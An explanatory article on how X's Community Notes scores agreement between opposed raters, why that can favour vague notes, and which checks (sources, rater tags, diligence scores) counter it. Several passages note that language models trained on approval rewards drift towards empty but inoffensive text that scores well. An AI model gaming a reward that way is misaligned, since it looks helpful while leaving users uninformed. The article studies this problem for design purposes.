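# Rewarding agreement across opposed groups without rewarding vagueness

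## How agreement between opposed groups is scored, and how a vague note can pass

Community Notes is the fact-checking programme of the social media platform X, formerly Twitter. Volunteer contributors write short notes that correct a post or add context to it, and other contributors rate those notes. X displays a note under the post once enough contributors "from different points of view" have rated it helpful. Twitter launched the programme as Birdwatch in January 2021. YouTube, TikTok and Meta have since launched similar programmes, according to *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026). The general idea of ranking text by the approval of people who usually disagree is called bridging-based ranking.

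In *The Making of Community Notes*, a 2024 interview with the team that built the programme, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues explain why they wanted a rule that rewards agreement between opposed groups. Professional fact-checks often took days, and small staffs could cover few posts. Many users also did not want a technology or media company to decide what was misleading. Requiring agreement between opposed groups addresses this distrust, but it also lets writers succeed easily by writing nothing that either side could dispute. Developers who train language models on the approval of opposed groups face the same difficulty, because training pushes a model towards text that earns the highest reward, the number that the training procedure assigns to each answer. The remedy in both settings is an informativeness requirement, which is a rule or score term that a text can satisfy only by giving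 the reader relevant, checkable content.

### From draft to publication

To join Community Notes, a user needs six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record under the platform's rules, according to a review of the programme's first four years, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025). New contributors can only rate notes. Their rating score rises when their rating of a note matches the note's eventual status, and once the score reaches 5, they can propose a note on any post. If enough users request a note on a post, X alerts the contributors whose earlier notes did best.

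Raters call a note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". They can also tick rating tags, ready-made reasons such as "addresses the claim" or "missing key points". In the original design, a note needed at least five ratings before its status could change from "needs more ratings" to "Currently Rated Not Helpful" or "Currently Rated Helpful". A note that reaches "Currently Rated Helpful" is published to all users.

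Most notes are never published. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) report a worldwide publication rate of 10.85%, based on X's public data up to June 2026, which covers about 2.3 million notes and 213 million ratings. Baxter and colleagues explain that contributors whose notes repeatedly fail can lose the right to write them. Contributors who want to keep writing therefore have a personal reason to learn what passes.

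### The agreement score

Birdwatch at first used a plain supermajority: a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". Such a rule cannot tell broad approval from the enthusiasm of one camp that happened to turn up in numbers. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, replaced it with a model that recommender systems use to predict what a person will like. X's software codes each rating as 1 (helpful), 0.5 (somewhat helpful) or 0 (not helpful) and then looks for the values that best reproduce all the ratings through one formula:

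> predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The overall mean reflects how readily raters generally call notes helpful. The rater intercept measures one person's leniency, since some people approve of nearly everything and others of very little. The two factors are the positions of the rater and the note on a single axis. The software places raters near each other when they have judged the same notes alike. It isn't given their political leanings, but the axis it derives from X's data runs roughly from left to right. The product of the two factors raises the predicted rating when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.

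The remaining term, the note intercept, is X's cross-group agreement score. It is high only when people who usually disagree with each other approve of the same text. Goyal and colleagues show that it amounts to subtracting the overall mean, the rater's leniency and the part explained by viewpoint from each rating, then dividing the sum of the remainders by the number of ratings plus a small constant. The result is close to an average rating with leniency and partisanship removed.

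The software minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values, and Wojcik and colleagues made the penalty on intercepts five times as heavy as the penalty on factors (0.15 against 0.03). The model therefore uses viewpoint to explain as much of the ratings as it can before it uses a note's general appeal.

In an invented example, the overall mean is 0.3 and ten raters have average leniency, with a factor of +1 for raters on one side and −1 for raters on the other. If five raters from each side all call a note helpful, viewpoint explains none of the ratings and the note's intercept is about 0.69. If one side approves and the other rejects, the note gets a factor of about 0.50 and an intercept of about 0.20. If all ten raters come from the same side and all approve, their ratings are 0.7 above the mean, and either the factor or the intercept could account for the gap. With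 the fivefold penalty on the intercept, the split with the smallest total penalty puts five sixths of the gap into the factor and one sixth into the intercept, so the note's intercept, which is its agreement score, is only about 0.12.

The usual intercept threshold for publication is 0.40. A note at −0.08 or below counts as not helpful, and notes in between await more ratings. Wojcik and colleagues set the publication threshold high because they thought it worse to publish a bad note than to miss a good one. X has since added other conditions. For example, the note's factor must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and some notes that raters tag with the same fault must meet a higher threshold. The intercept still decides most cases. When Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model, their note intercepts separated published from rejected notes almost perfectly (0.993 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and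 1 is perfect), while the note factor alone did no better than chance.

### The lowest approval rate among the groups

A simpler score needs no fitted model. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, describe a series of online dialogues in 2024 with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. For each statement they computed the share of each group that agreed and kept the lowest share:

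> lowest-group approval = the minimum, over all groups, of the share of the group that agrees

A statement with 90% approval in one group and 30% in the other scores 0.30. A statement with 60% approval in both scores 0.60 and ranks higher, although the two may have the same total number of supporters. At least 84% of participants on every side supported the statements that came out of the whole process.

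The method is easy to explain to the people it affects, which matters when neither side trusts the organisers. Its drawback is that somebody has to name the groups beforehand. When participants are grouped by age, gender and religiosity as well as nationality, a low figure in one small group can rule out a statement that bridges the main divide. That figure may be wrong, since participants vote on only a sample of the statements and a program infers the rest. Konya and colleagues therefore also ran X's model and kept statements that did well on either measure.

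### Why saying less can score more

Both scores depend only on ratings. A note's relevance to the post and the number of facts it contains affect its scores only if they change how raters rate it.

Suppose that a rater rejects a note if any claim in it seems wrong or slanted, and that each claim puts off a tenth of each group, independently of the others. A claim here is a single statement that a reader could check as true or false by itself. Then 90% of each group approves a note with one claim, about 66% approves a note with four, and everyone approves a note with none. Lowest-group approval falls with each added claim. The note intercept falls too, because the lost approval comes from both sides and viewpoint cannot explain it. This model oversimplifies how people rate. Its weak point is the assumption that nobody marks a note down for being empty, which is largely what the dispute about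 vagueness is about.

Wojcik and colleagues, among the designers of these systems, warned early that large groups of users might rate misleading or uninformative notes as helpful if the notes fitted what they already believed. *Bridging Systems* (2023), a survey of open problems in the field, says that rewarding approval from diverse audiences may encourage shallow content, such as cat memes, and raises the question of what "bridging-bait" would look like. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) warns that ranking systems built on language models risk elevating "generic, broadly appealing but insubstantial content". None of the three measures how often these problems occur.

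A little evidence suggests that cautious wording is harder to attack. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) compared the wording of posts on X with how hard people thought the posts were to fact-check. Posts with words such as "may" or "reportedly" tended to seem harder, perhaps because they assert nothing definite enough to refute. But the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.065), and all the measured features of wording together explained only 1.1% of the differences in perceived difficulty. The study also examined posts rather than notes, so it can support the argument about vague notes only by analogy.

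The single axis in X's model may add to the pressure to write vaguely. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted a second axis, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters along the political axis, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second axis and 11.7% of those that caused the most. The researchers point out that some of the unpublished notes may simply have been less helpful. Still, a writer who notices the pattern has a reason to leave out the official statistic or the health agency's finding, which is often what would have answered the post.

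### Whether raters reject empty notes themselves

X asks raters whether a note is helpful, not whether they agree with it. Konya and colleagues also mention this difference, since their own participants voted on agreement. A person can agree that crime is a serious matter and still find a note saying so useless. If enough raters on both sides find it useless, the note gets a low intercept without any change to the formula.

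Coleman recalls that when the Community Notes team showed early mock-ups to hundreds of people across the political spectrum, they consistently said they liked how specifically the notes dealt with the post. From browsing notes, the interviewer in *The Making of Community Notes* had the impression that the most polarised ones were less specific than the helpful ones. A polarised note might declare that the 2020 election was fair, while a helpful one said that a photograph was three years old. This is an anecdote, but it shows that a general statement can still divide people when it gives a verdict on a contested matter. Platitudes are the greater concern because they are both general and uncontested.

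Better evidence comes from survey experiments by Wojcik and colleagues. They showed Twitter users outside the programme a potentially misleading post, with or without a note, and asked whether they agreed with the post's main claim. In December 2021, with 38 notes and 7,387 respondents, notes selected by the new model reduced agreement with the claim by 41%, compared with 22% for notes that had won a supermajority. A second wave in April 2022, with 46 notes and 15,935 respondents, found a reduction of 26%. The December figure is probably too high, because the researchers used that wave to choose between algorithms. The April wave also included notes that scored somewhat below the threshold for publication, which may have lowered its figure. Respondents who saw a note were also 36% less likely to answer that they were not sure about the claim. Notes with no real content would be very unlikely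 to have these effects.

However, the results are averages over a few dozen notes, so several of those notes could still be empty. The results also come from a pilot with a few thousand contributors, who had little time to learn which kinds of notes pass.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports a wider impression among platforms that approval from diverse audiences goes with quality, and cites an internal Facebook study of comments from 2020. The study's signs of quality were less engagement with bullying and more "affiliative, helpful, and respectful language". Those are mostly signs of civility, and a courteous comment can have little substance.

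Two things weaken the raters' veto. First, Jay Baxter, the engineer who led the work on the algorithm, concedes that on topics where everyone agrees, raters will accept a note that is less well written or has a weaker source. Second, the system filters out some raters. The 2022 design computed provisional results, then dropped every rater whose early ratings matched those results less than 66% of the time. This removes careless and hostile raters, but it could also remove a strict rater who keeps marking bland notes as unhelpful while the majority lets them through.

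No known study measures whether notes on X have become vaguer over the years. Mohammadi and colleagues review research that bears on the question indirectly. Notes that stay on the post's topic receive higher helpfulness ratings, which counts against the worry. Notes in emotional language receive lower ratings, which rewards a neutral tone but not necessarily vague content. The risk is inferred from how the score works, not from a measured trend.

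### Four notes on one post

In an invented example, a post says that violent crime in a city doubled in a year. Police recorded 400 violent offences in the first year and 432 in the second, a rise of 8%. Contributors propose four notes, and every statement of fact in them is true.

| Note | Text | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | "Crime statistics are complex and people read them in different ways. It is worth consulting several sources." | 0.52 |
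| Specific | "Police recorded 400 violent offences the year before and 432 last year. That is a rise of 8%, not a doubling." | 0.42 |
| Accurate but one-sided | "Violent offences rose by 8%, from 400 to 432. The party behind this post voted to cut the police budget." | 0.15 |
| Padded | "Police recorded 432 violent offences last year. The force has 14 stations, dates from 1921 and publishes its figures every March." | 0.45 |

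The score handles the one-sided note well. The note's correction is right, but one camp rejects it because of its second sentence, so its score stays far below 0.40. The other three notes pass. A few raters reject the specific note because they distrust police figures, and a few others because they liked the post, while hardly anyone objects to anything in the vague note. The padded note looks well informed but leaves out the earlier figure, so readers cannot tell from it whether crime doubled.

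Changing the threshold cannot select the specific note alone, because it has the lowest score of the three that pass. Any threshold low enough to pass it also passes the vague and padded notes, and raising the threshold to 0.50 would leave only the vague note. Even at 0.40, a system that showed only the highest-scoring note would show the vague one. To favor the specific note, the designer needs information that the agreement score does not contain.

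Four countermeasures can supply it. The designer can require sources, ask raters whether the note answers the claim in the post, penalise text that makes few checkable claims, or seek agreement on facts instead of conclusions. Each can act at one or more of four places:

- The submission rule applies before anyone rates. It works as a gate, a pass-or-fail condition that a text must meet whatever its other scores, and a demand for a source fits here most easily.
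- The rater question determines what the approval is approval of. A designer can add a question about relevance, or put single facts to the vote in place of a whole note.
- The score can combine agreement with something else, such as the number of relevant, checkable claims in a text relative to its length.
- The training reward matters where a language model does the writing, for instance in an AI note writer, a program that proposes notes on X for human raters to judge. A penalty placed here changes the drafts themselves, before any rater sees them.

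## Requiring sources

The simplest informativeness requirement is that every note link to a source. Software can enforce this without changing the agreement formula, so it is the natural first step for a designer. However, the software can check only that a link is present.

### The rules on X, Meta and TikTok

X began requiring notes to cite sources on 17 October 2023, while false claims about the Israel-Hamas war were spreading on the platform. According to Engadget's *X now requires community fact checks to include sources* (2023), the company said that notes with sources were much more likely to earn "Helpful" status because raters and readers can verify them more easily. Before then, contributors could leave the source out, since "some helpful notes inherently do not need sources". For example, a note might point to a detail in the post's own photograph. X ended this exemption because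 it thought such notes were uncommon. Contributors who argue that a post needs no added context still do not have to cite anything, according to the longer extract that Social Media Today printed.

The obvious objection is that nobody vets the link. Engadget found no sign of guidelines on which kinds of source count. Elon Musk, the owner of X, had told contributors not to rely on press articles, but Social Media Today could not say what would happen to a note that cited one. In practice, raters decide whether a source counts, and they may not open the link.

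Meta's rule is stricter in one respect. In a request for advice from its Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, Meta explains that a note can be up to 500 characters long and must include exactly one supporting link. Raters can check a single link quickly, but a note that compares figures from two pages can cite only one of them. Meta also blocks links that seriously violate its policies, but this does not test whether the page supports the note. In the same document, Meta names the absence of a free press as a possible reason to keep the programme out of a country, because contributors there may find little to cite. A source requirement can therefore exclude accurate notes whose writers have no page to link to.

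X's developer documentation requires every note by an AI note writer to include a source link and be no longer than 280 characters. The program itself must also fill in a yes-or-no field stating whether its source is trustworthy.

TikTok doesn't mention a source rule in its pilot announcement, *Testing a new feature to enhance content on TikTok* (Presser, 2025), or its launch announcement, *Rolling out TikTok Footnotes in the US* (Presser, 2025). But The Express Tribune reports that TikTok confirmed one, and that the source may be a third-party site or another TikTok video. Indicator's *I reviewed 100 of TikTok's Footnotes so you don't have to* also describes a proposed footnote as a short comment and a link. If another video is enough, a contributor can satisfy the rule with one that is no better supported than the disputed video.

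### Whether notes with sources do better

X justified the rule with a correlation, and later research confirms that the correlation is strong. In *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*, Solovev and Pröllochs (2025) analysed 41,128 notes and 2.8 million ratings from October 2022 to June 2023. They modelled each note's share of helpful votes, controlling for the note's length, readability and tone, the post's topic, tone and age, and the standing of the post's author.

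The odds of a helpful vote were 2.70 times as high for notes with a link. Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so if 40% of raters approve of a note without a link, the ratio implies that about 64% approve of a similar note with one. No other feature in the model had an effect of comparable size. Additional links made little further difference.

The kind of source also mattered, but less. The table lists each kind's share of all links and the odds ratio for a helpful vote when a note cited it.

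| Kind of source | Share of links | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Professional fact-checkers | 3.3% | 1.41 |
| Social media posts | 14.0% | 1.39 |
| Public authorities | 18.3% | 1.20 |
| Media outlets | 50.1% | 1.17 |
| Encyclopaedias | 5.8% | 0.98 |
| Scientific literature | 7.0% | 0.88 |

The bottom row suggests that raters don't reliably reward the strongest evidence. This may be because they can compare a doctored clip with the original in a linked post within seconds, while a scientific paper takes effort to read and may be behind a paywall. The study did not test that explanation.

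Solovev and Pröllochs also looked up the political bias of the linked sites on Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates outlets and covered about half of the links. Notes that linked to a highly biased site were about 7% less likely to be judged helpful than notes that linked to a site with little bias. Left-leaning sources reduced a note's chance of being judged helpful somewhat more than right-leaning ones did (3.8% against 1.5%). *Who Checks the Checkers?* (2024) similarly concludes that X's algorithm filters out notes with lower-quality sources. So raters do some of the vetting that the rule doesn't, but the penalty for a partisan link is small compared with the advantage of having any link.

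This study counts every helpful vote equally, whereas the agreement score discounts votes that a rater's viewpoint explains. That limits what a designer can learn from it, because adding a link could in principle win a note many extra votes from one camp and none from the other. Studies that measure publication are more relevant, because a note on X needs cross-group agreement to be published.

Three such studies cover links to professional fact-checkers. Maldita.es' *Faster, trusted, and more useful* (2025) examines the 1,175,837 notes that contributors proposed in 2024. When the researchers downloaded the data, X was displaying 8.3% of all notes, 12% of those that cited a recognised fact-checker and 15.2% of those that cited a European one. Among published notes, the median delay after the post was about 90 minutes shorter for those that linked to a fact-checker than for all notes. Maldita.es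 is a fact-checking organisation and has an interest in the result, but Borenstein, Warren and colleagues found the same pattern in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025). After they removed notes on spam and notes that defended a post, 5% of the English notes in their data linked to a fact-checker. The share was 7% among notes rated helpful and 1% among notes rated unhelpful. Using data in 79 languages, Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo also found in *Community Notes* (2025) that notes linking to fact-checkers do better and that contributors rarely write them.

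The numbers depend on who counts as a fact-checker. An earlier study put the share at only 1.2%, possibly because, as Borenstein and colleagues point out, it used a shorter list of organisations and classed newspapers' fact-checking desks as news. Citing a trusted source also does not settle every dispute. In a sample of 20,000 widely rated notes, raters praised the sources more often when notes linked to fact-checkers than when they did not, but they also more often marked the sources as missing or unreliable.

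None of this shows that adding a link to a note makes people approve of it. Solovev and Pröllochs suggest that a link may reflect the writer's effort and knowledge, and a careful writer would probably produce a better note even without one. The post matters too, because when a false claim is easy to refute, a contributor can also readily find a page to link. Fact-checkers choose claims that evidence can settle, so notes that cite them already address claims that are easier to resolve.

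### Whether the rule changed anything

These figures do not show what effect the rule had. Solovev and Pröllochs's data end four months before the rule began. Maldita.es's data begin after it, and its analysis compares notes that cite one kind of source with notes in general. Borenstein and colleagues pool notes from January 2021 to January 2025.

The rule probably had a modest effect. Before it was introduced, 88.66% of the notes in Solovev and Pröllochs's data already had a link, so it could change little more than a tenth of them. In the earlier illustration, raters approve of 40% of notes without a link and 64% of notes with one. If adding links had raised approval of the unlinked notes from 40% to 64%, average approval would have risen by less than three percentage points. The true gain would probably be smaller, since a writer who adds a link only because the form requires one may not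 have done any research. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, later found links in a similar share of human-written notes, 87.8%, and in every AI note, although its sample differs from the earlier one.

X's public files would allow a proper test of the rule. They contain each note's text and status history, which Maldita.es used, as well as the individual ratings. An analyst would begin by plotting the weekly share of notes that contain a link, before and after 17 October 2023. If that share barely moved, the rule could hardly have caused a change in anything else.

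Notes that say a post needs no context can serve as a comparison group, because they did not have to carry a link before or after that date. An analyst could measure how much approval, publication and agreement scores changed for notes that call a post misleading, then subtract the change for exempt notes over the same weeks. Exempt notes are plentiful, making up more than a quarter of the English notes that Borenstein and colleagues downloaded. This comparison assumes that both kinds of note would otherwise have followed the same trend, which an analyst could partly check using data from the months before October.

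A second comparison could follow individual writers. Those who had always linked to sources had nothing to change, while those who seldom did had to add them or stop writing. If the second group's notes improved, the comparison could show whether the same people wrote better notes or the weaker writers simply left. The difference matters to a designer because a rule that makes people give up also loses the occasional good note they would have written.

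A plain comparison of September with November would mislead because the war changed what people posted about. Engadget also reports that thousands of new contributors joined within days and that X claimed to have made notes appear much faster. Maldita.es could not obtain the text of 118,373 of its notes, about a tenth, and if unlinked notes vanish from the files more often than linked ones, the early figures will overstate the share of notes with links. Above all, the analyst would have to open a sample of the links, because a rise from 89% to 100% means little if the new links lead to pages that have nothing to do with the note.

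### What a link leaves unchecked

All four notes on the crime post from the previous section could meet a source requirement. The vague note ("Crime statistics are complex...") could link to an encyclopaedia article on crime statistics. The padded note could link to the police force's own website, which would confirm the number of stations and the founding date. The one-sided note could cite a record of the budget vote. The specific note would also pass, so the order of the four by agreement score would not change. A link might even help the vague note, since raters may assume that the note is based on research.

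A link can fail in three ways. The page may be irrelevant to the post, it may be relevant but not support the note's claim, or it may fully support a claim that was not worth making. Software can look for the first two faults by comparing texts. The third matters most for vagueness, and a supporting source does not prevent it.

The best measurement of the first two faults comes from Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Crowd*. Their system, CrowdNotes+, uses language models both to write notes on health posts and to judge them. The judging part puts each note through three gates in a fixed order:

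- Relevance: does at least one cited source add facts or context that help a reader evaluate the claim in the post?
- Correctness: does the note represent its sources without errors, exaggeration or selective framing?
- Helpfulness: does the note help readers to understand or question the post, by the criteria that X gives its raters?

A note that fails one gate does not reach the next. For the first two gates, the software downloads each linked page, splits it into overlapping passages and keeps the passage from each page that most resembles the post. OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 then compares these passages with the post, and then with the note. For the third gate, Wu and colleagues trained a smaller model, HealthJudge, on X raters' verdicts on health notes.

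They ran 1,268 human-written notes through the gates. X's raters had found half of them helpful and half unhelpful.

| Outcome | 634 notes rated helpful | 634 notes rated unhelpful |
|---|---|---|
| Failed relevance | 10.7% | 28.6% |
| Passed relevance, failed correctness | 14.0% | 27.1% |
| Passed both, failed helpfulness | 2.1% | 38.8% |
| Passed all three | 73.2% | 5.5% |

(The paper's text gives 11.7% for the first figure, but its results table implies 10.7%.) About a quarter of the notes that people with opposed views had approved therefore failed a basic check of their sources. One of these notes was attached to a post claiming that the American Heart Association had warned of irreversible heart damage in 90% of vaccinated people. The note linked to a general page from the association about heart disease risks that did not mention COVID-19 vaccines. Two experts examined the 89 approved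 notes that had relevant sources but failed on correctness. They found claims that the source did not support, distorted or selective readings, and conclusions broader than the evidence allowed.

The heart example also shows a general problem with source checks. The accurate correction is that the association issued no such warning, but a writer can seldom link to a page that proves this. A strict relevance check will therefore reject some true notes of this kind.

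The true share of bad notes may also be lower than the share in the table. GPT-4.1 saw only one passage from each page, which the software had chosen for its similarity to the post. A sentence elsewhere on the page might have supported the note. Three graduate students reviewed 100 of the model's relevance judgements and, by majority, accepted every one, but they read the same selected passages along with the model's reasoning, so they could not notice what the selection had missed. Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy. That is plausible, but the results would look much the same if raters did not open the links.

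For the problem of vagueness, the wording of the gates matters more than the percentages. The relevance gate compares the source with the post, and the correctness gate checks whether the note distorts the source. If the vague note on crime linked to the police's annual figures, it should pass both, because the figures bear directly on the post and the note asserts nothing about them that could be a distortion. Only the helpfulness gate could stop it, but HealthJudge learned its standard from X's raters, who may themselves tolerate empty notes. To catch such a note, a designer would have to check whether the note itself states the fact from the source that answers the post.

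Among the notes that raters rejected, 44% passed both source gates. Good sources are not enough to make raters find a note useful, and a system that published every well-sourced note would publish many that people on both sides had rejected.

### Models that write from sources

Wu and colleagues also tested 15 language models as writers, using either links supplied by a person or sources the models found themselves. Of the human notes that had been rated helpful, 75.2% passed both source gates. On the same posts, 87.9% of GPT-4.1's notes passed with the same links. The pass rate for OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons before it answers, was 87.7% with the human links and 94.2% with its own sources. Small models did worse than people. Ministral-8B's pass rate was 56.9% with the human links. In a separate comparison, annotators preferred o3's note to the human note in 87 of 100 pairs.

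The gates favour the models somewhat. The models wrote from selected passages, the same kind of extract that the judge checked, whereas a human contributor may have drawn on the whole page. GPT-4.1 was also judging some of its own work. However, the annotators also preferred the models' work, and their preference does not depend on the gates. Some of the sources the models chose were poor. In one case a human contributor had cited the original study in a medical journal, and the model chose a press release about it.

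These models were instructed to write from sources. Developers can also reward models during training for supporting their answers with sources, and have tried to do so for several years. OpenAI's WebGPT, which Nakano, Hilton and colleagues described in 2021, searched the web and collected quotations to support its answers. People compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict which answer they would prefer. Judges preferred the best version's answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true but only 54% were both true and informative, so about a fifth of all its answers were true but uninformative.

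GopherCite, a DeepMind model from 2022, had to back each answer with a verbatim quotation. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues asked raters whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. The model met both conditions on 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that called for explanations. When it declined to answer the third of questions it was least certain about, the figures rose to 90% and 80%. Declining is often the right thing to do, but a designer who looked only at those percentages would reward a model for answering fewer questions. The researchers also warned that a source can support a claim that is false.

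More recent work removes the human judge from the reward. SelfCite, by Chuang and colleagues (2025), tests a citation by deleting the cited sentences and measuring how much less likely the model is to produce the same statement. It then keeps only the cited sentences and checks whether the statement remains likely. A citation earns a high reward if it is both necessary and sufficient. The method raised citation quality by up to 5.3 points on a benchmark of long documents. The 100-point measure combines how fully the citations support the statements with how few of them are superfluous.

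This tests source support far better than checking for a link, and it needs no raters. But it scores only how well a citation supports a statement, whatever the statement is. "The force publishes its figures every March", with a citation to the exact line on the police website, would score very well.

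## Asking raters whether the note answers the claim

Someone who has just read a post can usually tell within seconds whether a statement in the note was worth making, which a program that compares the statement with its citation cannot do. The designer can therefore ask raters for that judgement on the rating form, next to the question of whether the note is helpful. X has collected such answers for years through its rating tags, though they have only a small effect on which notes it publishes.

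### What the forms ask

On X, raters can tick reasons after giving their overall verdict. *COMMUNITYNOTES* (Xing, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) lists eight reasons for calling a note helpful and ten for calling it unhelpful, after merging two near-duplicates and dropping "other". Four of these relate to vagueness.

| Tag | Kind | What it can reveal about an empty note |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses the claim | Praise | Few raters should tick it if the note avoids the post's point |
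| Provides important context | Praise | Less, since a general remark can pass for context |
| Missing key points | Criticism | It fits both a vague note and a padded one |
| Note not needed | Criticism | Little, since it is often a judgement on the post |

Other options for praising a note include "clearly written" and "uses unbiased language". A rater could honestly tick both for a note that says only that crime statistics are complex.

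Meta's contributors must rate a note "helpful" or "not helpful", with no middle option. They can then indicate what influenced them, such as the note's relevance to the post, clarity or neutral language. Whether a note is relevant is a weaker test than whether it answers the claim. The padded note on the crime post is relevant but leaves out the earlier figure.

Meta ties publication to the helpful-or-not choice and gives the optional reasons no stated role. It does act on the answers to a separate question, though. When its software finds identical or nearly identical posts, Meta asks contributors whether the note belongs on those posts too, and adds it only if enough of them agree. A platform could use a similar question to check that a note answers the original post.

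YouTube's 2024 announcement of its notes trial described a three-point helpfulness rating followed by a question about the rater's reasons. Its examples of reasons were good sources and clear, neutral writing, neither of which requires the note to answer the claim. TikTok also has contributors rate its footnotes for helpfulness. A public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025) points out that Meta and TikTok release neither their algorithms nor their contributors' ratings. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether raters' reasons affect which notes appear on those platforms.

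### Where tags affect publication on X

The agreement score uses only the overall verdict, so a note's intercept doesn't change even if every rater who approves of the note also ticks "addresses the claim". X's software uses tags elsewhere, mostly to stop notes that would otherwise pass.

#### The raised threshold

X's ranking guide raises the usual threshold of 0.40 to 0.50 when a note has attracted an unusual amount of one criticism. The software takes one tag at a time, say "missing key points", and finds everyone who ticked it on the note. It then weights each tick by how far the rater stands from the note on the viewpoint axis:

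> weight of a tick = 1 / (1 + (distance ÷ reference distance)⁵)

The distance between a rater and a note is the gap between their factors. The reference distance is set so that 40% of all rater-note pairs are closer than it. A tick from a rater at the reference distance counts as 0.5. At half that distance it counts as 0.97, and at twice that distance it counts as 0.03, so one critic at the shorter distance counts as much as 32 at the longer one.

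The software adds up the weights. If a note's total exceeds a fixed minimum and is in the top 5% for that tag among notes with an intercept above 0.40, the note's intercept must reach 0.50.

X uses the weighting because people far from a note's viewpoint may use critical tags too freely. Without it, a hostile camp could raise the threshold for any note by agreeing to tick the same fault. Organisers have already asked people to rate notes a certain way, and could also ask them to choose certain tags. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a particular note "not helpful". The note had earned "helpful" status about three hours after a contributor proposed it, and lost it after about a day. The order of events does not prove that the appeal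 caused the change. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre, found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and another one.

The formula protects a note only from raters whose past ratings place them far from it on the axis. Contributors who have usually rated like the note's supporters would keep their full weight, whatever their motives. The protection is also weaker for a note near the middle of the axis, where a bland note is likely to be, because no group of raters is far from it. But this also lets complaints from both sides count against a bland note.

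The "missing key points" tag, the closest to a complaint about emptiness, triggers this rule. X's guide introduces the rule with the case of a note that looks helpful but misses key points or lacks sources. It exempts "note not needed" and the tag for typos or unclear language. But the rule has weaknesses as a defence against vagueness. An empty note still passes if it is popular enough, like the vague crime note with its score of 0.52. And because the test compares notes with each other, a note would need more complaints to stand out if notes in general became emptier.

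#### The diligence score

Xing and colleagues outline how X's software uses a separate "diligence" model to find agreement about a note's faults. The software fits this model after the main ones, using the same kind of factorisation, but the model predicts raters' complaints about the note's accuracy or sourcing instead of their verdict on its helpfulness.

As with the verdicts, complaints from one side alone hardly affect the note's diligence intercept, but complaints from both sides raise it. Despite the name, a high diligence intercept means that people who usually disagree consider the note careless. Above a set level, X withholds the note even if its agreement score is high enough for publication.

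This applies the idea of cross-group agreement to criticism, and it is harder to exploit than a plain count of complaints. But it covers only accuracy and sourcing, so it doesn't catch notes that leave out key points. For example, "Crime statistics are complex" is accurate, and its writer can easily find a page that supports it. Only the raised threshold takes "missing key points" into account.

#### Other uses of tags

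According to X's *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a note also needs a higher score when the tag "incorrect" is "surprisingly popular" among raters who would be expected to use it rarely on such a note. Their complaints are informative because their usual loyalties do not explain them. A designer could apply the same test to "missing key points", but X describes it only for "incorrect".

Tags can also affect whose ratings count. X's *Contributor scores* explains that raters lose standing, and can drop out of the final scoring, if they approve of notes that others have widely tagged as harassment or abuse. Raters face no such penalty for approving of notes tagged as missing the point.

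The last use comes closest to requiring raters to praise the content. Once a note has earned a status, the software looks for two tags to display as the explanation. Xing and colleagues report that if it can't find two that match the status, the note goes back to "needs more ratings". A note can therefore reach the required agreement score and still fail because too few raters gave a reason. But any two matching tags are enough, so the vague crime note could pass with "clearly written" and "uses unbiased language" even if nobody ticked "addresses the claim". Requiring "addresses the claim" to be one of the two tags would make this step check for informativeness without adding a question to the form.

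### What raters tick on AI and human notes

The fullest recent count of tags comes from the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which compares AI note writers with people. It covers 423,915 notes and about 35.5 million ratings from September 2025 to March 2026. The researchers identified AI accounts by a marker in X's enrolment data. They found 27, of which 24 wrote notes, and those notes made up 7.4% of the total.

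| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of notes | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Published | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Rated not helpful | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Still needing more ratings | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| "Addresses the claim", among helpful ratings | 71.8% | 65.4% |
| "Cites good sources", among helpful ratings | 59.2% | 53.6% |
| "Note not needed", among not-helpful ratings | 50.6% | 42.4% |

Raters who liked an AI note also ticked "provides important context" in 67.7% of cases and "clearly written" in 66.7%. Raters who disliked a note complained of opinion, speculation or bias less often when it was written by AI than when it was written by a person. AI notes had a higher publication rate than human notes in every main topic, including politics, where 15.8% of AI notes were published, compared with 5.7% of human notes.

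The writers that succeed most often with raters of opposed views also get more credit for answering the post, which suggests at first sight that they aren't winning agreement by saying nothing. The AI notes are also longer, with a median of 363 characters against 245 for human notes. However, links may account for much of the extra length, because the measured text includes web addresses and AI notes had 2.2 links on average against 1.4 for human notes.

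The comparison also mixes the quality of the writing with the choice of post. AI writers choose which posts to take on, and they labelled 39.4% of theirs as containing manipulated media, three times the human share. Whether a photograph was doctored is easier to settle than a claim about economic policy, whoever writes the note. AI writers can also submit only notes that mark a post as misleading, while 17.6% of human notes mark the post as not misleading. Xing and colleagues explain that X does not display those notes. Excluding them, and assuming the study counts none of them as published, raises the human rate to about 11%, which still leaves much of the AI notes' lead.

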